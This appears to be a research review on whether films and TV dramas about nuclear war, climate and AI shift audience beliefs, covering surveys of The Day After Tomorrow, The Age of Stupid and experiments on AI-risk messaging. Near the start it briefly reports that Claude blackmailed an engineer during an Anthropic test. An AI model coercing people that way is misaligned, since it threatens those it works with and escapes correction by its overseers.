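Doctors agree that treatment protects most babies of HIV-positive mothers from infection, and a pollster can ask viewers what share it protects. Researchers disagree widely about the chance that AI will cause human extinction, so there is no agreed number, and a character who stated one with a doctor's confidence would mislead the audience. The same is true of most of what campaigners want viewers to believe about the future.

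Some facts about AI are as easy to check as the one in *Grey's Anatomy*, though. For example, Claude blackmailed an engineer in a test by Anthropic. A drama could have two characters mention the test, and researchers could survey regular viewers before and after the broadcast, as Kaiser did. Viewers who learned this fact might conclude from it either that the danger is real or that the tests are working.

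Getting viewers to act is a bigger obstacle. A soap opera viewer worried about HIV could ring a number that evening, and a viewer of *The Pitt* can register as a donor in minutes. Both actions help someone even if nobody else takes them. A viewer worried about losing control of AI can write to a legislator or give money to a campaign, but neither achieves much unless many others do the same. Kaiser found that viewers of *ER* cared less about its health policy storylines than about the main characters' personal dramas, which is discouraging for anyone whose message is about regulation.

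Another Norman Lear Center experiment suggests that the way a story solves its problem affects support for policy. Stories about unfair health care did most for public support for fairer policies when they also described a change to the system. When an individual solved the problem instead, support for changing the system was lower than after a story with no solution. Films about AI often end with a hero who destroys the machine. If the finding carries over, such an ending could leave viewers less interested in laws on AI, even if the rest of the film is accurate. An adviser might do more good by working on the ending than on the laboratory dialogue.

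Korobkova, Giaccardi Vargas and colleagues (2026) interviewed ten television writers and producers, mostly from medical shows, for *The Future is Now*. They expected most AI storylines to be negative, partly because a "hero doctor" fighting an "evil AI" fits easily into the shows they already make. The writers said they find advice from advocacy groups useful, but those on broadcast networks and newer series said their executives avoid subjects that might cause controversy. A network that will show an AIDS hotline number may refuse to show the address of a group that lobbies for limits on AI companies.

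The storyline most similar to AI risk in the health programme's own records is the *Madam Secretary* episode about a nuclear false alarm. Like AI risk, it involved a catastrophe that had not happened and a disputed policy. The share of Democratic viewers who could define "hair-trigger alert" rose from 55.3 to 75.3 per cent, according to Hollywood, Health & Society. But Kim detected no change in viewers' support for anti-nuclear policies.

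## Films about nuclear war and climate change

Some dramas about nuclear war and climate change have reached far bigger audiences than *Madam Secretary*, and researchers have surveyed their viewers too. Both subjects resemble AI existential risk more than HIV or organ donation do, because the danger is technical, lies mostly in the future and would affect almost everyone. Viewers were usually more worried afterward, but the worry tended to fade within weeks. The most popular climate film made some viewers less sure that the climate would change.

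### *The Day After*

In November 1983 the American network ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear war and its effects on ordinary people in the Midwest. More than 80 million Americans watched, over a third of the population, and some estimates put the audience at about 100 million. An audience that large makes the film a strong test of whether a single drama can shift national opinion in one evening.

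The Defense Department would lend resources to *The Day After* only if the filmmakers changed the script, according to GBH's *Forty years after The Day After* (2023). Officials were concerned that the script did not make clear that the Soviet Union had caused the attack. The filmmakers refused because they wanted to show what would happen to everyday Midwesterners, not make a war film. The dispute was political rather than scientific. NASA similarly turned down *Red Planet* to protect its image. An AI company whose staff advised on a film about an AI disaster might well set a similar condition.

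Americans' views on nuclear policy hardly changed on the evening *The Day After* was broadcast, although many people had expected the film to turn them against the arms race. *Before and after the day after* (Crossen, Smith and colleagues, 1986) compared two nationwide telephone surveys, one just before the broadcast and one just after it. The surveys were only a few hours apart, so other news could hardly have caused a change or hidden one. But people answered before they had talked about the film with anyone, so the surveys would have missed a slower change.

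Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, looked for other kinds of change. They surveyed households two weeks before the broadcast and the same people again afterwards, asking how much nuclear war was on their minds and whether they thought their own political actions could help to prevent it. They concluded that press reports of the opinion polls had given the wrong impression of the film. The two sets of findings are compatible, because someone can think about nuclear war more often and still hold the same opinion about missiles.

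In a smaller study, students who watched the film felt more negative about nuclear weapons afterwards. The 316 students who had not watched it became more favourable to nuclear warfare over time, while the viewers did not. Perhaps discussion of the broadcast made non-viewers think about nuclear war without seeing the film's images of its victims. Most other studies of the film did not find this pattern, so it may have been chance. Still, any study of a famous film has the problem that people who never saw it are also affected by it, so they make a poor comparison group.

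Trippenbach and colleagues credit *The Day After* with raising public concern about an existential threat, but national surveys give this claim only limited support. In a master's thesis at the University of Chicago, Powell found that Americans' expectations of nuclear war had peaked in 1982 and were already falling when the film was shown. Neither the film nor the publicity about "nuclear winter", the theory that smoke from burning cities would block out the sun, reversed the decline. The film may still have raised concern, because people can become more distressed about a war without thinking it more likely.

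### *The Day After Tomorrow* and its scientists

In Roland Emmerich's disaster film *The Day After Tomorrow* (2004), global warming shuts down the ocean current that warms the North Atlantic. Within days, tornadoes destroy Los Angeles, a wave floods Manhattan and a new ice age begins, while the American vice-president ignores a scientist's warnings. Between 70 and 100 million people had seen the film in cinemas by mid-September 2004.

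The film's main science consultant, the climate scientist Michael Molitor, predicted that it could do more good than all the scientific work and congressional testimony put together, according to *Third in a 5-part series* (2015), a retrospective on the film. He was counting on its large audience more than on an accurate plot. *Double Impact* (Reusswig, Schwarzkopf and Pohlenz, 2004), a study for the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, compared the film's main claims with the science. The film was right that humans are changing the climate and that this melts ice and makes weather more extreme. Scientists disputed whether the current could shut down but could not rule it out. The tsunami-like storm surges and the sudden temperature drops of 150 degrees Fahrenheit were false, and a new ice age was very improbable at best.

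Other scientists disagreed about whether to welcome the film. Wallace Broecker, who first linked ocean currents to abrupt changes in climate, called it "wolf-crying science", but he conceded that no researcher would turn down the chance to be heard. *Cinematic Arguments* (2006), a conference paper on the debate, quotes him and Janet Sawin of the Worldwatch Institute, who feared that the film's events were so extreme that viewers would think them impossible and stop worrying about climate change altogether. Surveys in three countries soon tested whether the film had this effect.

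### American viewers and non-viewers

Anthony Leiserowitz, who studies public opinion on climate change, realised from the trailers that he could treat the film's release as a natural experiment. He surveyed a national sample a week before the film opened and a second sample four weeks later. The second included extra viewers so that he could compare them with people who had not seen the film. He published the results in *Before and After The Day After Tomorrow* (2004).

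In the second survey, 83 per cent of viewers were concerned about global warming, compared with 72 per cent of non-viewers. More than 80 per cent of viewers expected warming to make extreme weather more intense over the next 50 years, compared with 72 per cent of non-viewers. Leiserowitz reports these figures in *The Day After Tomorrow*, a later essay named after the film, and also found that viewers were more supportive of climate policy. The differences remained after he adjusted for demographic and political factors. Viewers were also more likely to say they felt comfortable talking about climate change with friends and family, according to Sierra Club's *Lights, Camera, Climate*.

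Leiserowitz concludes that a film can have social impact on a large scale, but his figures suggest a small national effect. About 10 per cent of Americans saw the film. Even if it caused the whole 11-point difference in concern, it would have raised national concern by only about one point. He also planned a third survey, four months after the release, to find out whether the effects lasted, but he does not report its results in his essay.

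The most revealing difference was that viewers were more likely than non-viewers to believe that global warming could shut down the Gulf Stream or bring on a new ice age, as it does in the film. People who followed climate science might already have known about the Gulf Stream, but they would also have known that an ice age was very unlikely. Some viewers therefore probably learned the ice age idea from the film, just as readers in the laboratory experiments learned planted errors. This evidence suggests that the film taught a defensible idea and a false one together.

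The Program on International Policy Attitudes (PIPA), an American research group, got a different result when it polled 753 Americans in the second week of June 2004, less than three weeks after the film opened. PIPA's *Majority Willing to Accept Increased Costs of $15 a Month* (2004) reported that watching the film "did not significantly affect attitudes". If a tenth of the sample, about 75 people, had seen it, a difference between viewers and non-viewers would have had to be around ten percentage points to be distinguishable from chance. The poll could easily have missed an effect as large as the one Leiserowitz found. It therefore doesn't refute his result, but it makes a much larger effect unlikely.

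### British and German filmgoers

British and German researchers questioned the same people before and after the film, which Leiserowitz did not do. For *Does tomorrow ever come?* (2006), Lowe, Brown and colleagues approached filmgoers in the foyer of a Norwich cinema in June 2004 and asked them to fill in almost identical questionnaires on the way in and out. They said they were from the local university but did not mention its climate centre, so that people would feel less pressure to sound green. Of the 404 people who took part, 301 completed both questionnaires.

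Average concern about climate change rose from 4.20 to 4.39 on a five-point scale, an effect of about d = 0.2. Of the respondents, 61 per cent gave the same answer both times, about 26 per cent became more concerned and 12 per cent became less concerned. Concern about radioactive waste and species loss also rose, although the film is about neither, so it seems to have made people more uneasy about the environment in general.

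At the same time, the audience came to think they were less likely to experience climate change in their lifetimes. Their average rating of that likelihood fell from 5.55 out of 8 before the film to 5.32 after it. The change was small but unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.01). Most people in the discussion groups that followed did not believe the events on screen could happen.

Viewers had also learned more about the film's mechanism than about the greenhouse gas emissions behind it, which a climate campaigner would care about. When Lowe and colleagues asked what had caused the sudden change in the film, 83 per cent named fresh water flowing into the North Atlantic and only 30 per cent named greenhouse gases. About 16 per cent blamed the hole in the ozone layer, and 7 per cent blamed scientists drilling in the ocean.

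Kirby argued that audiences cannot separate real science from invented science on screen. Lowe and colleagues say their results contradict him, because viewers plainly treated the film as fiction. Viewers did treat the film as a whole that way, but one participant complained that you could not tell "exactly where the truth ended and Hollywood started", and said that knowing would have given the film more impact. This is the difficulty Kirby describes, and it made the participant discount the true parts along with the false ones.

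The German study was larger and found a bigger drop in belief. Reusswig and colleagues questioned 1,118 people in six cities before and after the film. The share who thought a change in the global climate "very probable" fell from 41.8 to 25.7 per cent. Most of those who changed their minds moved only to "rather probable", so the share of outright doubters rose only from 9.1 to 11.4 per cent. The fall is easier to trust than a rise would have been, because the researchers had expected the film to strengthen belief, and people answering a climate institute's questionnaire have more reason to exaggerate their belief than to understate it.

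About four weeks later the researchers telephoned some of these people again. The table shows answers from the roughly 100 people they could match across all three rounds.

| Answer given by the German filmgoers | Before the film | Straight after | Four weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change is very probable | 48 | 30 | 33 |
| Climate change is rather probable | 44 | 62 | 54 |
| Climate change is improbable | 7 | 7 | 12 |
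| Protecting the climate is expensive but necessary and affordable | 55 | 66 | 46 |
| Protecting the climate is not all that expensive | 41 | 29 | 52 |

The doubt lasted, but the change in opinion about costs did not. After the film, more people thought climate protection was a costly necessity. A month later, more people thought it would not cost much than had thought so before the film. These figures are weak evidence of how long a film's effects last, because the sample was small and only the most willing people answered the telephone. Still, they raise the possibility that a film's confusing ideas last longer than its call to action.

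The British evidence on whether the effect lasted comes from an even smaller group of eleven people. Straight after the film, 44 per cent of the Norwich audience said they would try to do more about climate change, but only 3 per cent intended to join an environmental group or lobby the government. A month later, Lowe and colleagues held three discussion groups with the eleven. Some had begun to recycle more, but most said the urgency had worn off as they returned to daily life.

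### *The Age of Stupid* after fifteen months

*The Age of Stupid* (2009) is a British film that mixes drama and documentary. Pete Postlethwaite plays a survivor in 2055 who looks through footage from 2008 and asks why nobody acted in time. The footage is real and shows damage from Hurricane Katrina and oil pollution in Nigeria. The film also briefly explains two climate policies. Its makers wanted to turn 250 million viewers into climate activists, so it was more like entertainment-education than a Hollywood disaster film.

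*The Age of Stupid* was much more realistic than *The Day After Tomorrow*, but the psychological changes it caused were short-lived. Howell's *Lights, camera … action?* reported a survey that began with 241 people at an Edinburgh cinema in March 2009 and questioned them before the film, straight after it and about ten weeks later. Howell (2014), in *Investigating the long-term impacts of climate change communications*, added a fourth round in June 2010, about fifteen months after the screening, and 104 of the original participants completed it.

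People left the cinema more motivated to act and more confident that they could do something about climate change. Both effects had disappeared after ten weeks and did not return. Agreement with "I can do something to prevent climate change/global warming getting worse" rose from 89 to 94 per cent, then fell to 88 and finally to 87. Belief that lobbying politicians was worthwhile was 89 per cent at the start and 80 per cent at the end. The film probably did not cause that drop, since the Copenhagen climate conference took place between the last two surveys and ended without a binding treaty.

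These viewers had little room to change, because 86.5 per cent of those who stayed in the study were already "very concerned" about climate change before the film started. The people who dropped out had been somewhat less engaged. Howell had no comparison group, because she would have needed similar people willing to avoid the film for fifteen months. If motivation was falling across the country in that period, the film may have slowed the fall among its viewers, but Howell could not have detected this.

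Howell's most useful results for an evaluator are about self-reports. After ten weeks, twenty of those who completed the study said the film had made them decide to go on holiday without flying that year. Nine of them flew anyway, about as many as one would expect if the decision had made no difference. People who had decided against flying for other reasons were much more likely to keep to their decision.

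Many participants also changed their account of why they had acted. In the last survey, more of them credited the film with habits such as turning down the heating than a year earlier. For many of these habits, at least half of those who now credited the film had previously given another reason for doing the same thing. An AI safety group that asked viewers whether a film had led them to write to a politician would probably get answers that overstate the film's effect in the same way. It could avoid this by asking the politician's office how many letters came in.

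### Selection effects

Self-selection could account for part of the difference between American viewers and non-viewers, even after Leiserowitz's adjustments. It would also help reconcile his results with the European ones. If American viewers were more convinced than non-viewers beforehand, the film could have made them less convinced, as it did the Germans, and they could still have been more convinced than non-viewers a few weeks later. Alternatively, Americans may have been less convinced than Germans to begin with, so the film had more room to persuade them. Distinguishing between these explanations would require interviews with the same Americans before and after they saw the film.

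Selection cannot explain the British and German results in the same way, because the researchers compared people with themselves, but it does affect how far those results apply to other people. According to a column on Big Think, political films mostly reinforce the views of people who already agree. Few Republicans went to see *Fahrenheit 9/11*, Michael Moore's attack on President Bush, and few non-religious people went to *The Passion of the Christ*.

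How much this matters depends on the kind of film. In Norwich, only 5 per cent of the audience said they came because they were interested in climate change or environmental films, while three-quarters came because they liked the trailer. In Germany, 36 per cent gave an interest in the climate as one of their reasons. Howell thinks films like *The Age of Stupid* suit people who are not yet engaged with climate change, but those people did not come to the Edinburgh screenings. This is a reason for an AI safety group to advise on a thriller or a popular series before paying for a film about AI safety, even if the thriller includes much less of the message.

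### News coverage

*The Day After Tomorrow* received more than ten times as much news coverage as the 2001 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate science. Some of the film's influence must therefore have come from articles about it. According to the Big Think column, such coverage is the most important effect of these films because it reaches people who would never buy a ticket.

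Media coverage cannot explain the changes in the British and German cinemas, because people answered the two questionnaires just before and just after the film. It could have affected Leiserowitz's results in either direction. People who watched the film may also have read more articles about it, which would make the film's effect look larger than it was. If the articles made some non-viewers more concerned, the difference between the groups would have been smaller.

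Leiserowitz and Philip Solomon Hart observed the effect of the publicity more directly, using traffic figures from six websites about global warming, some of which campaign groups and research institutes had set up or adapted for the film. Visits were higher than usual from 10 days before the release to 19 days after it. Only preview audiences had seen the film before its release, so trailers and news stories must have caused most of the early increase. Two research institutes that launched their pages on the day of the release missed the first week of extra interest.

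Campaigners can use this period of attention even if they did not advise on the film. But it lasted only about a month, and visiting a website shows curiosity rather than a change of mind. *Artificial* opens on Christmas Day, so an AI safety group that wants to answer questions about the film would need its material online by 15 December.

### Disaster without despair

Studies of viewers found little support for some climate researchers' worry that images of catastrophe leave people feeling helpless. In Norwich, fewer than 5 per cent of the audience thought there was no point in doing anything. German viewers became more optimistic that humanity could still limit climate change, and 82 per cent took the film's message to be that people should protect the climate to avoid a disaster. Howell's viewers did not generally feel disempowered either.

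This result may not carry over fully to AI. Many people in these audiences chose actions such as recycling or driving less, and a worried viewer of a film about AI has no such habit to take up. Even with those options available, some of the British participants said the film made them want to act without telling them how. One thought the BBC would have ended it with a sentence explaining what to do. A consultant who cannot change the plot might still persuade a producer to add a closing caption or a website address, which would cost almost nothing.

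### Whether a more accurate film would have done better

Reusswig and colleagues think that German viewers' belief in climate change fell because they expected slow warming that would mostly harm distant countries, while the film showed a sudden freeze in rich ones. About 80 per cent thought that the film exaggerated but had a basis in real science, so they did not dismiss it. The researchers suggest that viewers instead transferred their doubts about the events on screen to climate change itself.

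If this explanation is right, a film in which a machine seizes control of the world in an afternoon could leave some viewers more worried about computers in general but less inclined to believe that people might lose control of AI. An adviser might prevent that by persuading the writer to slow the takeover down or to show the ordinary decisions that led to it. But speed makes such a film exciting, and the ice age in *The Day After Tomorrow* still arrives in days even though Molitor advised on the film.

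Viewers might also doubt an accurate story about a helpful, polite AI system that slowly acquires power, because it would clash with the picture of AI in films such as *The Terminator*, just as the ice age in the climate film clashed with the idea of slow warming. German filmgoers did learn unfamiliar ideas from the climate film, though. When researchers asked them for an example of what they had learned, 19 per cent mentioned the role of the oceans and 8 per cent the speed at which the climate could change, and both ideas have a basis in science.

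No one showed these audiences a realistic version of *The Day After Tomorrow*, so we can't tell from the surveys how much of the doubt came from its errors. The climate episode of *Madam Secretary* provides some indirect evidence. Its plot was more plausible, and it increased belief in climate change where the disaster film had reduced it, though the two studies differed in country, year, length and audience. Together, the episode and *The Age of Stupid* suggest that realism may help audiences believe in a danger but does not stop their motivation to act from fading.

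## Studies of films, fiction and other media about AI

Nobody appears to have surveyed audiences before and after *The Terminator*, *Ex Machina* or any other famous film about AI, as researchers did for *The Day After Tomorrow*. The closest evidence comes from experiments that reminded people of such films, one experiment that showed a full-length film about a robot, and surveys of people who watch a lot of science fiction. More research has tested articles, headlines and talks that explicitly warn about AI, which gives some idea of how much people's views of AI can change in one sitting.

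### Reminders of killer robots

In its complaint about *The Terminator*, the Future of Life Institute assumes that films affect how people judge real machines. Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter, political scientists at the University of Massachusetts at Amherst, tested this for autonomous weapons in a 2018 study, which they summarise in Good Authority. Campaigners for a ban call these weapons "killer robots", and people who favour developing them accuse the campaigners of using science fiction to scare the public.

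Young and Carpenter surveyed a representative sample of 1,000 Americans to test whether the phrase "killer robots" made people more hostile to autonomous weapons. They also asked everyone which hit films and franchises on a list they had seen. Half the sample answered this before giving an opinion on the weapons, and half afterwards. Neither the phrase nor the reminder of the films had a significant effect across the sample. When people explained their opinions in their own words, few mentioned science fiction. Most gave philosophical, moral or tactical reasons for not letting machines decide whom to kill.

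People who had seen many of the films were more opposed to autonomous weapons than other respondents, and more strongly opposed if they had gone through the list first. Because this subgroup was small, the result is more likely to be a fluke than one for the whole sample would be, but it makes sense that a reminder would work best on people who had seen many of the films.

The experiment can't show that the films had no influence. *The Terminator* was 34 years old in 2018, so any influence it had probably reached both halves of the sample long before the survey. Listing the titles only tests whether reminding people of the films has a further effect.

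Pictures from the films had little more effect than the titles. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment run in March 2020 on a representative sample of 1,936 American adults. Everyone read a short definition of AI. Some people then read a sentence about how AI could improve lives, some read that it "could spell the end of humanity", some read both and some read neither. The researchers also showed some people pictures of film villains: Ultron from the *Avengers* series and a Terminator robot with the logo of Skynet, the AI that built it. Others saw the virtual assistants Siri and Alexa, others saw two friendly household robots, and the rest saw no picture.

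Participants then rated their support for AI from 0 to 4. The pictures alone made no significant difference. People who read the hopeful sentence supported AI more than people who read the warning (d = 0.17), but neither group differed significantly from people who read neither.

The pictures affected support only in combination with the words. Support was lowest, at 2.22, among people who read the warning and saw the film villains, and highest, at 2.70, among those who read the hopeful sentence and saw Siri and Alexa. This gap overstates the effect because it compares the two most extreme of sixteen groups of about 120 people. With groups that small, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 0.3 points between the highest and the lowest. Still, the words and picture reinforce each other in both of these groups, and Bingaman and colleagues found that the interaction was statistically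 significant.

If a film villain affects opinion mainly when someone also reads a warning, the effect of an AI film may depend on the news coverage around it. That is another reason for an AI safety group to have its own material ready when a film opens.

### What people already think a dangerous AI is like

Two other surveys from 2020 suggest that *The Terminator* dominates the public's idea of AI less than campaigners fear. The survey with the film villains also asked people what first came to mind when they thought about AI. In *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022) report that only 35 of the 1,936 people mentioned *The Terminator* or Skynet, and 203 mentioned any science fiction. Another 554 mentioned robots, and films may have influenced those answers. Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute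 was talking about the pictures that editors put beside articles on AI, and she could be right about editors while overestimating how much their readers think of *The Terminator*.

Nader, Toprac and colleagues (2022), in *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media*, surveyed 1,222 Americans. When asked which images they associated with AI, 647 people chose helpful robots and 527 chose killer robots. When given a list of things AI might be able to do and asked to tick all that applied, 228 ticked taking over the world and 87 ticked feeling emotion.

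Even if everyone who ticked emotion also ticked world domination, 141 of the 228, about three in five, would have thought that AI could take over without feeling anything. A ticked box is weak evidence of how someone imagines a takeover, and some people may imagine a machine that is hostile without having emotions. But the result casts some doubt on the claim that films have taught people to expect an angry machine. An adviser who spends a whole meeting removing a robot's hatred from a script may be correcting a mistake that most viewers who worry about AI don't make.

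### A full-length robot film

*Meaning Through Fiction* (2016) reports what may be the only experiment to compare a full-length film about an intelligent machine with an unrelated film. Participants watched either a film with a humanoid robot in a main role or a control film, and answered questions afterwards and again two weeks later.

People who had seen the robot film had a clearer understanding of humanoid robots. Those with a clearer understanding felt more connected to the robots, and those who felt more connected were more willing to buy or use one. The results were stable after two weeks, so a single film can affect its viewers for at least that long.

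The experiment shows only that the film changed viewers' understanding. The researchers did not control the later steps in the causal chain, and someone who already loved gadgets might have scored highly on every measure. Viewers' clearer idea of robots may also be inaccurate, just as pupils learned wrong ideas about microwaves from *The Core*.

The experiment also did not measure anything about danger. If its results apply to AI films in general, they are slightly worrying for campaigners, because an absorbing robot character may make people want the product. Some viewers of *Ex Machina*, for example, may remember their fondness for Ava better than her betrayal of Caleb.

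Researchers at Penn State asked 379 people aged 60 to 86 to list up to three films featuring a robot that they remembered watching. The more sympathy people felt for the robot, the more positive they felt about robots in general. But people who already like robots probably find it easier to sympathise with one on screen, so the films may not have caused the difference in attitudes.

### People who watch a lot of science fiction

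Surveys that ask people how much science fiction they watch have not found that watching it makes them afraid of AI. Brewer and colleagues interviewed people in March 2020 and interviewed 1,205 of them again that autumn. How often people watched science fiction predicted neither their support for AI in March nor any change in that support by the autumn.

People who followed technology news nearly every day did become more supportive of AI than people who rarely followed it, by about 0.3 points on the same five-point scale. News about AI at the time was more often hopeful than alarming.

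Science fiction did make a difference in combination with other habits. Among people who followed technology news closely, those who watched more science fiction became more supportive of AI. Among people who often talked about technology with friends and family, those who watched more became less supportive. But together these combinations explained less than 1 per cent of the variation in people's views.

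Science fiction fans view some technologies more favourably than other people do. Among 1,015 American adults surveyed in February 2024, those who watched more science fiction were more supportive of developing a way to upload human minds to a computer, even though the television series *Black Mirror* has shown an uploaded mind being tortured. But Young and Carpenter found that keen viewers opposed autonomous weapons more than others did.

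None of this shows how the films affect people, because people who are excited by technology are more likely to choose science fiction. Interviewing people twice, as Brewer and colleagues did, helps to establish whether the viewing or the support came first, but enthusiasts might still have become more supportive over the six months between interviews for reasons unconnected to films.

The lack of a link between science fiction and support for AI is equally hard to interpret. If AI enthusiasts choose the genre and the films then frighten them a little, the two effects could cancel out in a survey. This may have happened with the American audience of *The Day After Tomorrow*. A question about "science fiction" also groups *Wall-E* with *The Terminator*, so averaging could hide the effect of either film.

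Nader and colleagues asked people whether entertainment media portray AI realistically. The AI in *Black Mirror* seemed realistic to 57 per cent of them, compared with 35 per cent for the AI in the *Terminator* films.

People who found the portrayals realistic were more optimistic about AI's future. Among those with a definite view on both questions, 83 per cent of people who found the portrayals realistic were optimistic, compared with 64 per cent of people who found them unrealistic. Those who found them realistic were also a little more likely to think that AI could take over the world (24 per cent, compared with 19 per cent). With groups of 455 and 175 people, this smaller gap could easily be chance, although Nader and colleagues report the relationship as statistically significant.

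In this survey, finding AI fiction realistic was associated mainly with optimism. That gives supporters of advising little reason to expect that a more realistic film would make people take the danger more seriously. But the survey doesn't show whether realistic films make people hopeful or whether hopeful people are more inclined to believe what they see. *The Social Impact of AI and Robot Representations in Science Fiction*, a Hungarian review of English-language research up to 2025, concludes that science fiction's influence on lay people is complex and depends heavily on context.

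### Articles, videos and headlines about extinction

Rahmani and colleagues found that stories and plain explanations change beliefs by about the same amount on average, so the effects of explicit warnings are a reasonable guide to what a film could achieve. Several groups have tested explicit warnings about AI, usually by surveying people online immediately after they read or watch one.

In April 2023, the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that tries to make the public aware of threats to humanity, tested seven news items on 350 Americans, 50 per item. Before and after showing each item, it asked people to name three events that could cause human extinction within a century, to estimate the chance that AI would do so, and to rate their concern from 0 to 10. Beforehand, about 12 per cent named AI.

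Every item raised the average estimate of the chance of extinction, by between about 4 and 11 percentage points. The largest increase followed an article in *Time* by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known proponents of the view that superhuman AI would kill everyone. Concern rose by between 0.7 and 1.5 points. In an earlier round with 500 American and Dutch participants, the average estimate rose by a similar amount, from 13.5 per cent to 20.3 per cent.

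These increases are large, but the method probably produced some of them. Someone who has just read that AI could wipe out humanity and is then asked what could wipe out humanity knows which answer the researcher expects. There was no comparison group, and nobody checked whether participants still held the new view a month later.

The measure of awareness was also one-sided. The researchers counted a person as more aware if AI appeared on their list for the first time or moved up it, but treated a fall the same as no change. Some people would have reordered their lists whatever they had read, and about half of those changes would have counted as increased awareness.

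The Existential Risk Observatory suggests that trusted outlets persuade people more, since awareness rose for 52 per cent of people who saw an item from *The Economist* and about 30 per cent of those who saw one from Fox News. That may be right, but with 50 people per item each figure could be off by about 13 points, and the items made different arguments. The Fox News video raised people's estimates of the chance of extinction by about as much as the *Economist* item did.

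A more careful experiment, *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026), found that a warning about AI changed some views but did not clearly change the one that matters most to campaigners. The researchers randomly assigned people to read one of five packets of articles and kept the 815 who passed a reading test. One packet, which they called Doomsday, contained three published articles about catastrophic risks from AI, and 97 people read it.

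The Doomsday readers came to see AI's effect on society as much less positive, and they lost confidence that testing can make AI safe. Hou and colleagues measured the strength of the evidence for each change with a Bayes factor, which is how many times better the data fit a change than no change. It was about 147,000 for the effect on society and 37 for safety testing.

The evidence was inconclusive on the fear that people could lose control of AI. With only 97 readers, the study could easily have missed a modest change. To avoid repetition, the researchers also asked different questions about loss of control before and after the reading, which can hide a change in opinion or make one appear where there was none. They also changed the questions about safety testing, so that result is less secure than the one about AI's effect on society.

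The other four packets were neutral explanations of either chatbots or recommendation systems. For each subject, one version used human-like language, such as "how they think", and the other avoided it. The wording had little or no effect on what readers believed. An adviser who removes every line in which a character says that the AI "wants" something would therefore probably do little to change what audiences believe.

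There was also some evidence that people who read the Doomsday packet described chatbots in more human-like terms afterwards, although nobody had edited the articles to encourage this. If a film about a dangerous AI has the same effect, it could strengthen the picture Javorsky objects to.

### Whether extinction crowds out other worries

Some critics fear that talk of extinction distracts the public from the harm AI is already doing, and they could object to a film for the same reason. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested for this distraction in three experiments with a total of 10,800 participants from the United States and Britain. They showed people headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, about harms such as biased decisions and disinformation, or about its benefits.

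Hoes and Gilardi found that headlines about AI catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe and no less worried about present harms. This is the most reliable result in the section because the sample was large and they published their analysis plan in advance. A film might hold people's attention for much longer than a headline does, but there is no good reason to expect the effect to reverse.

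Participants in the same experiments were much more worried about present harms than about catastrophe, both before and after reading about catastrophe. This is an obstacle for campaigners on extinction, and it fits the finding by Trippenbach and colleagues that people prefer messages about jobs and children.

Messages that don't mention a loss of control can also change support for regulation. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, found that messages about AI's effect on the environment changed how much people wanted governments to regulate AI.

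### A book talk at Harvard

In March 2026 Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raised objections and let the audience ask questions. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience and published the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

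About 180 people attended the event, and 89 completed matching surveys before and after it. They estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, assuming that companies developed it largely unimpeded. The average estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Most respondents did not change their estimate. Of the 35 who did, 29 raised it and 6 lowered it.

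| How much people had heard about the subject before | Number | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60 per cent | 0 per cent | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39 per cent | 10 per cent | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22 per cent | 3 per cent | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0 per cent | 20 per cent | −4 points |

People who said they had known little about the subject changed their views most, which is encouraging for anyone hoping to reach a cinema audience. But Kestin and Soares asked about prior knowledge only after the event. People impressed by the talk might well have decided that they had known very little before it, which would produce the same pattern.

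The study has more serious problems. It had no comparison group, and one of its two authors was the man whose argument it tested. Of the 129 people who completed the first survey, 40 could not be matched to a second one, and these may have included the people who liked the talk least. Although the survey was anonymous, the audience may also have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker, who was still in the room.

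The newcomers were not typical of the public either, because they had chosen to attend an evening event about a book with that title. Before Soares spoke, 93 per cent of the 89 agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The Edinburgh audience for *The Age of Stupid* was just as convinced about climate change, and the extra motivation it felt after the film had disappeared ten weeks later. Nobody has reported what the Harvard audience thought in May.

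An hour with Soares raised the audience's estimate by about 6 points, and Yudkowsky's magazine article raised its readers' estimate by 11. The article's readers started much lower, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but they don't suggest that a long event with a live speaker changes people's estimates more than an article does.

### The experiment that nobody appears to have run

No trial from 2025 or 2026 appears to have randomly assigned people to watch a film or series about AI and then measured their beliefs about the dangers of AI. None appears to have compared versions of an AI story written with and without expert advice. Recent research on AI films still relies on surveys. *Shaping Machines in Our Image* (Negi, Negi and colleagues, 2026), for example, describes a survey of 151 students at an Indian university.

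The studies of articles and talks make it likely that a film with a clear message about AI risk would shift its viewers' opinions for a short time. They give no indication of whether an accurate film would shift opinions further than a silly one. It is also unclear whether an accurate film would give viewers a better understanding of the danger, because none of these studies tested whether people could explain how an AI without malice might harm them. Javorsky wants to correct people's understanding of this, and a film could raise everyone's concern without doing so.

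Such a trial would be fairly easy to design. Researchers would randomly assign people to a scene revised with expert advice, the writer's version from before the advice, or something unrelated. A similar study has already tested two versions of the abortion storyline in *American Crime*. In the new trial, researchers would then ask participants how worried they were about AI and whether an AI would have to hate people to be dangerous, and ask both questions again a month later.

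The trial would have to be large, because the two versions would differ from each other less than either would differ from no film. Suppose the advised scene had the average effect that Rahmani and colleagues found for dramas, d = 0.24, and the original had half that effect. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need about 1,100 people in each group, or 3,300 in all. Hou and colleagues paid participants $16.50 each. At that rate, the participants would cost about $54,000, before recruitment company fees and follow-up costs. In May 2026, the Future of Life Institute set aside almost five times that amount to engage storytellers on AI safety.

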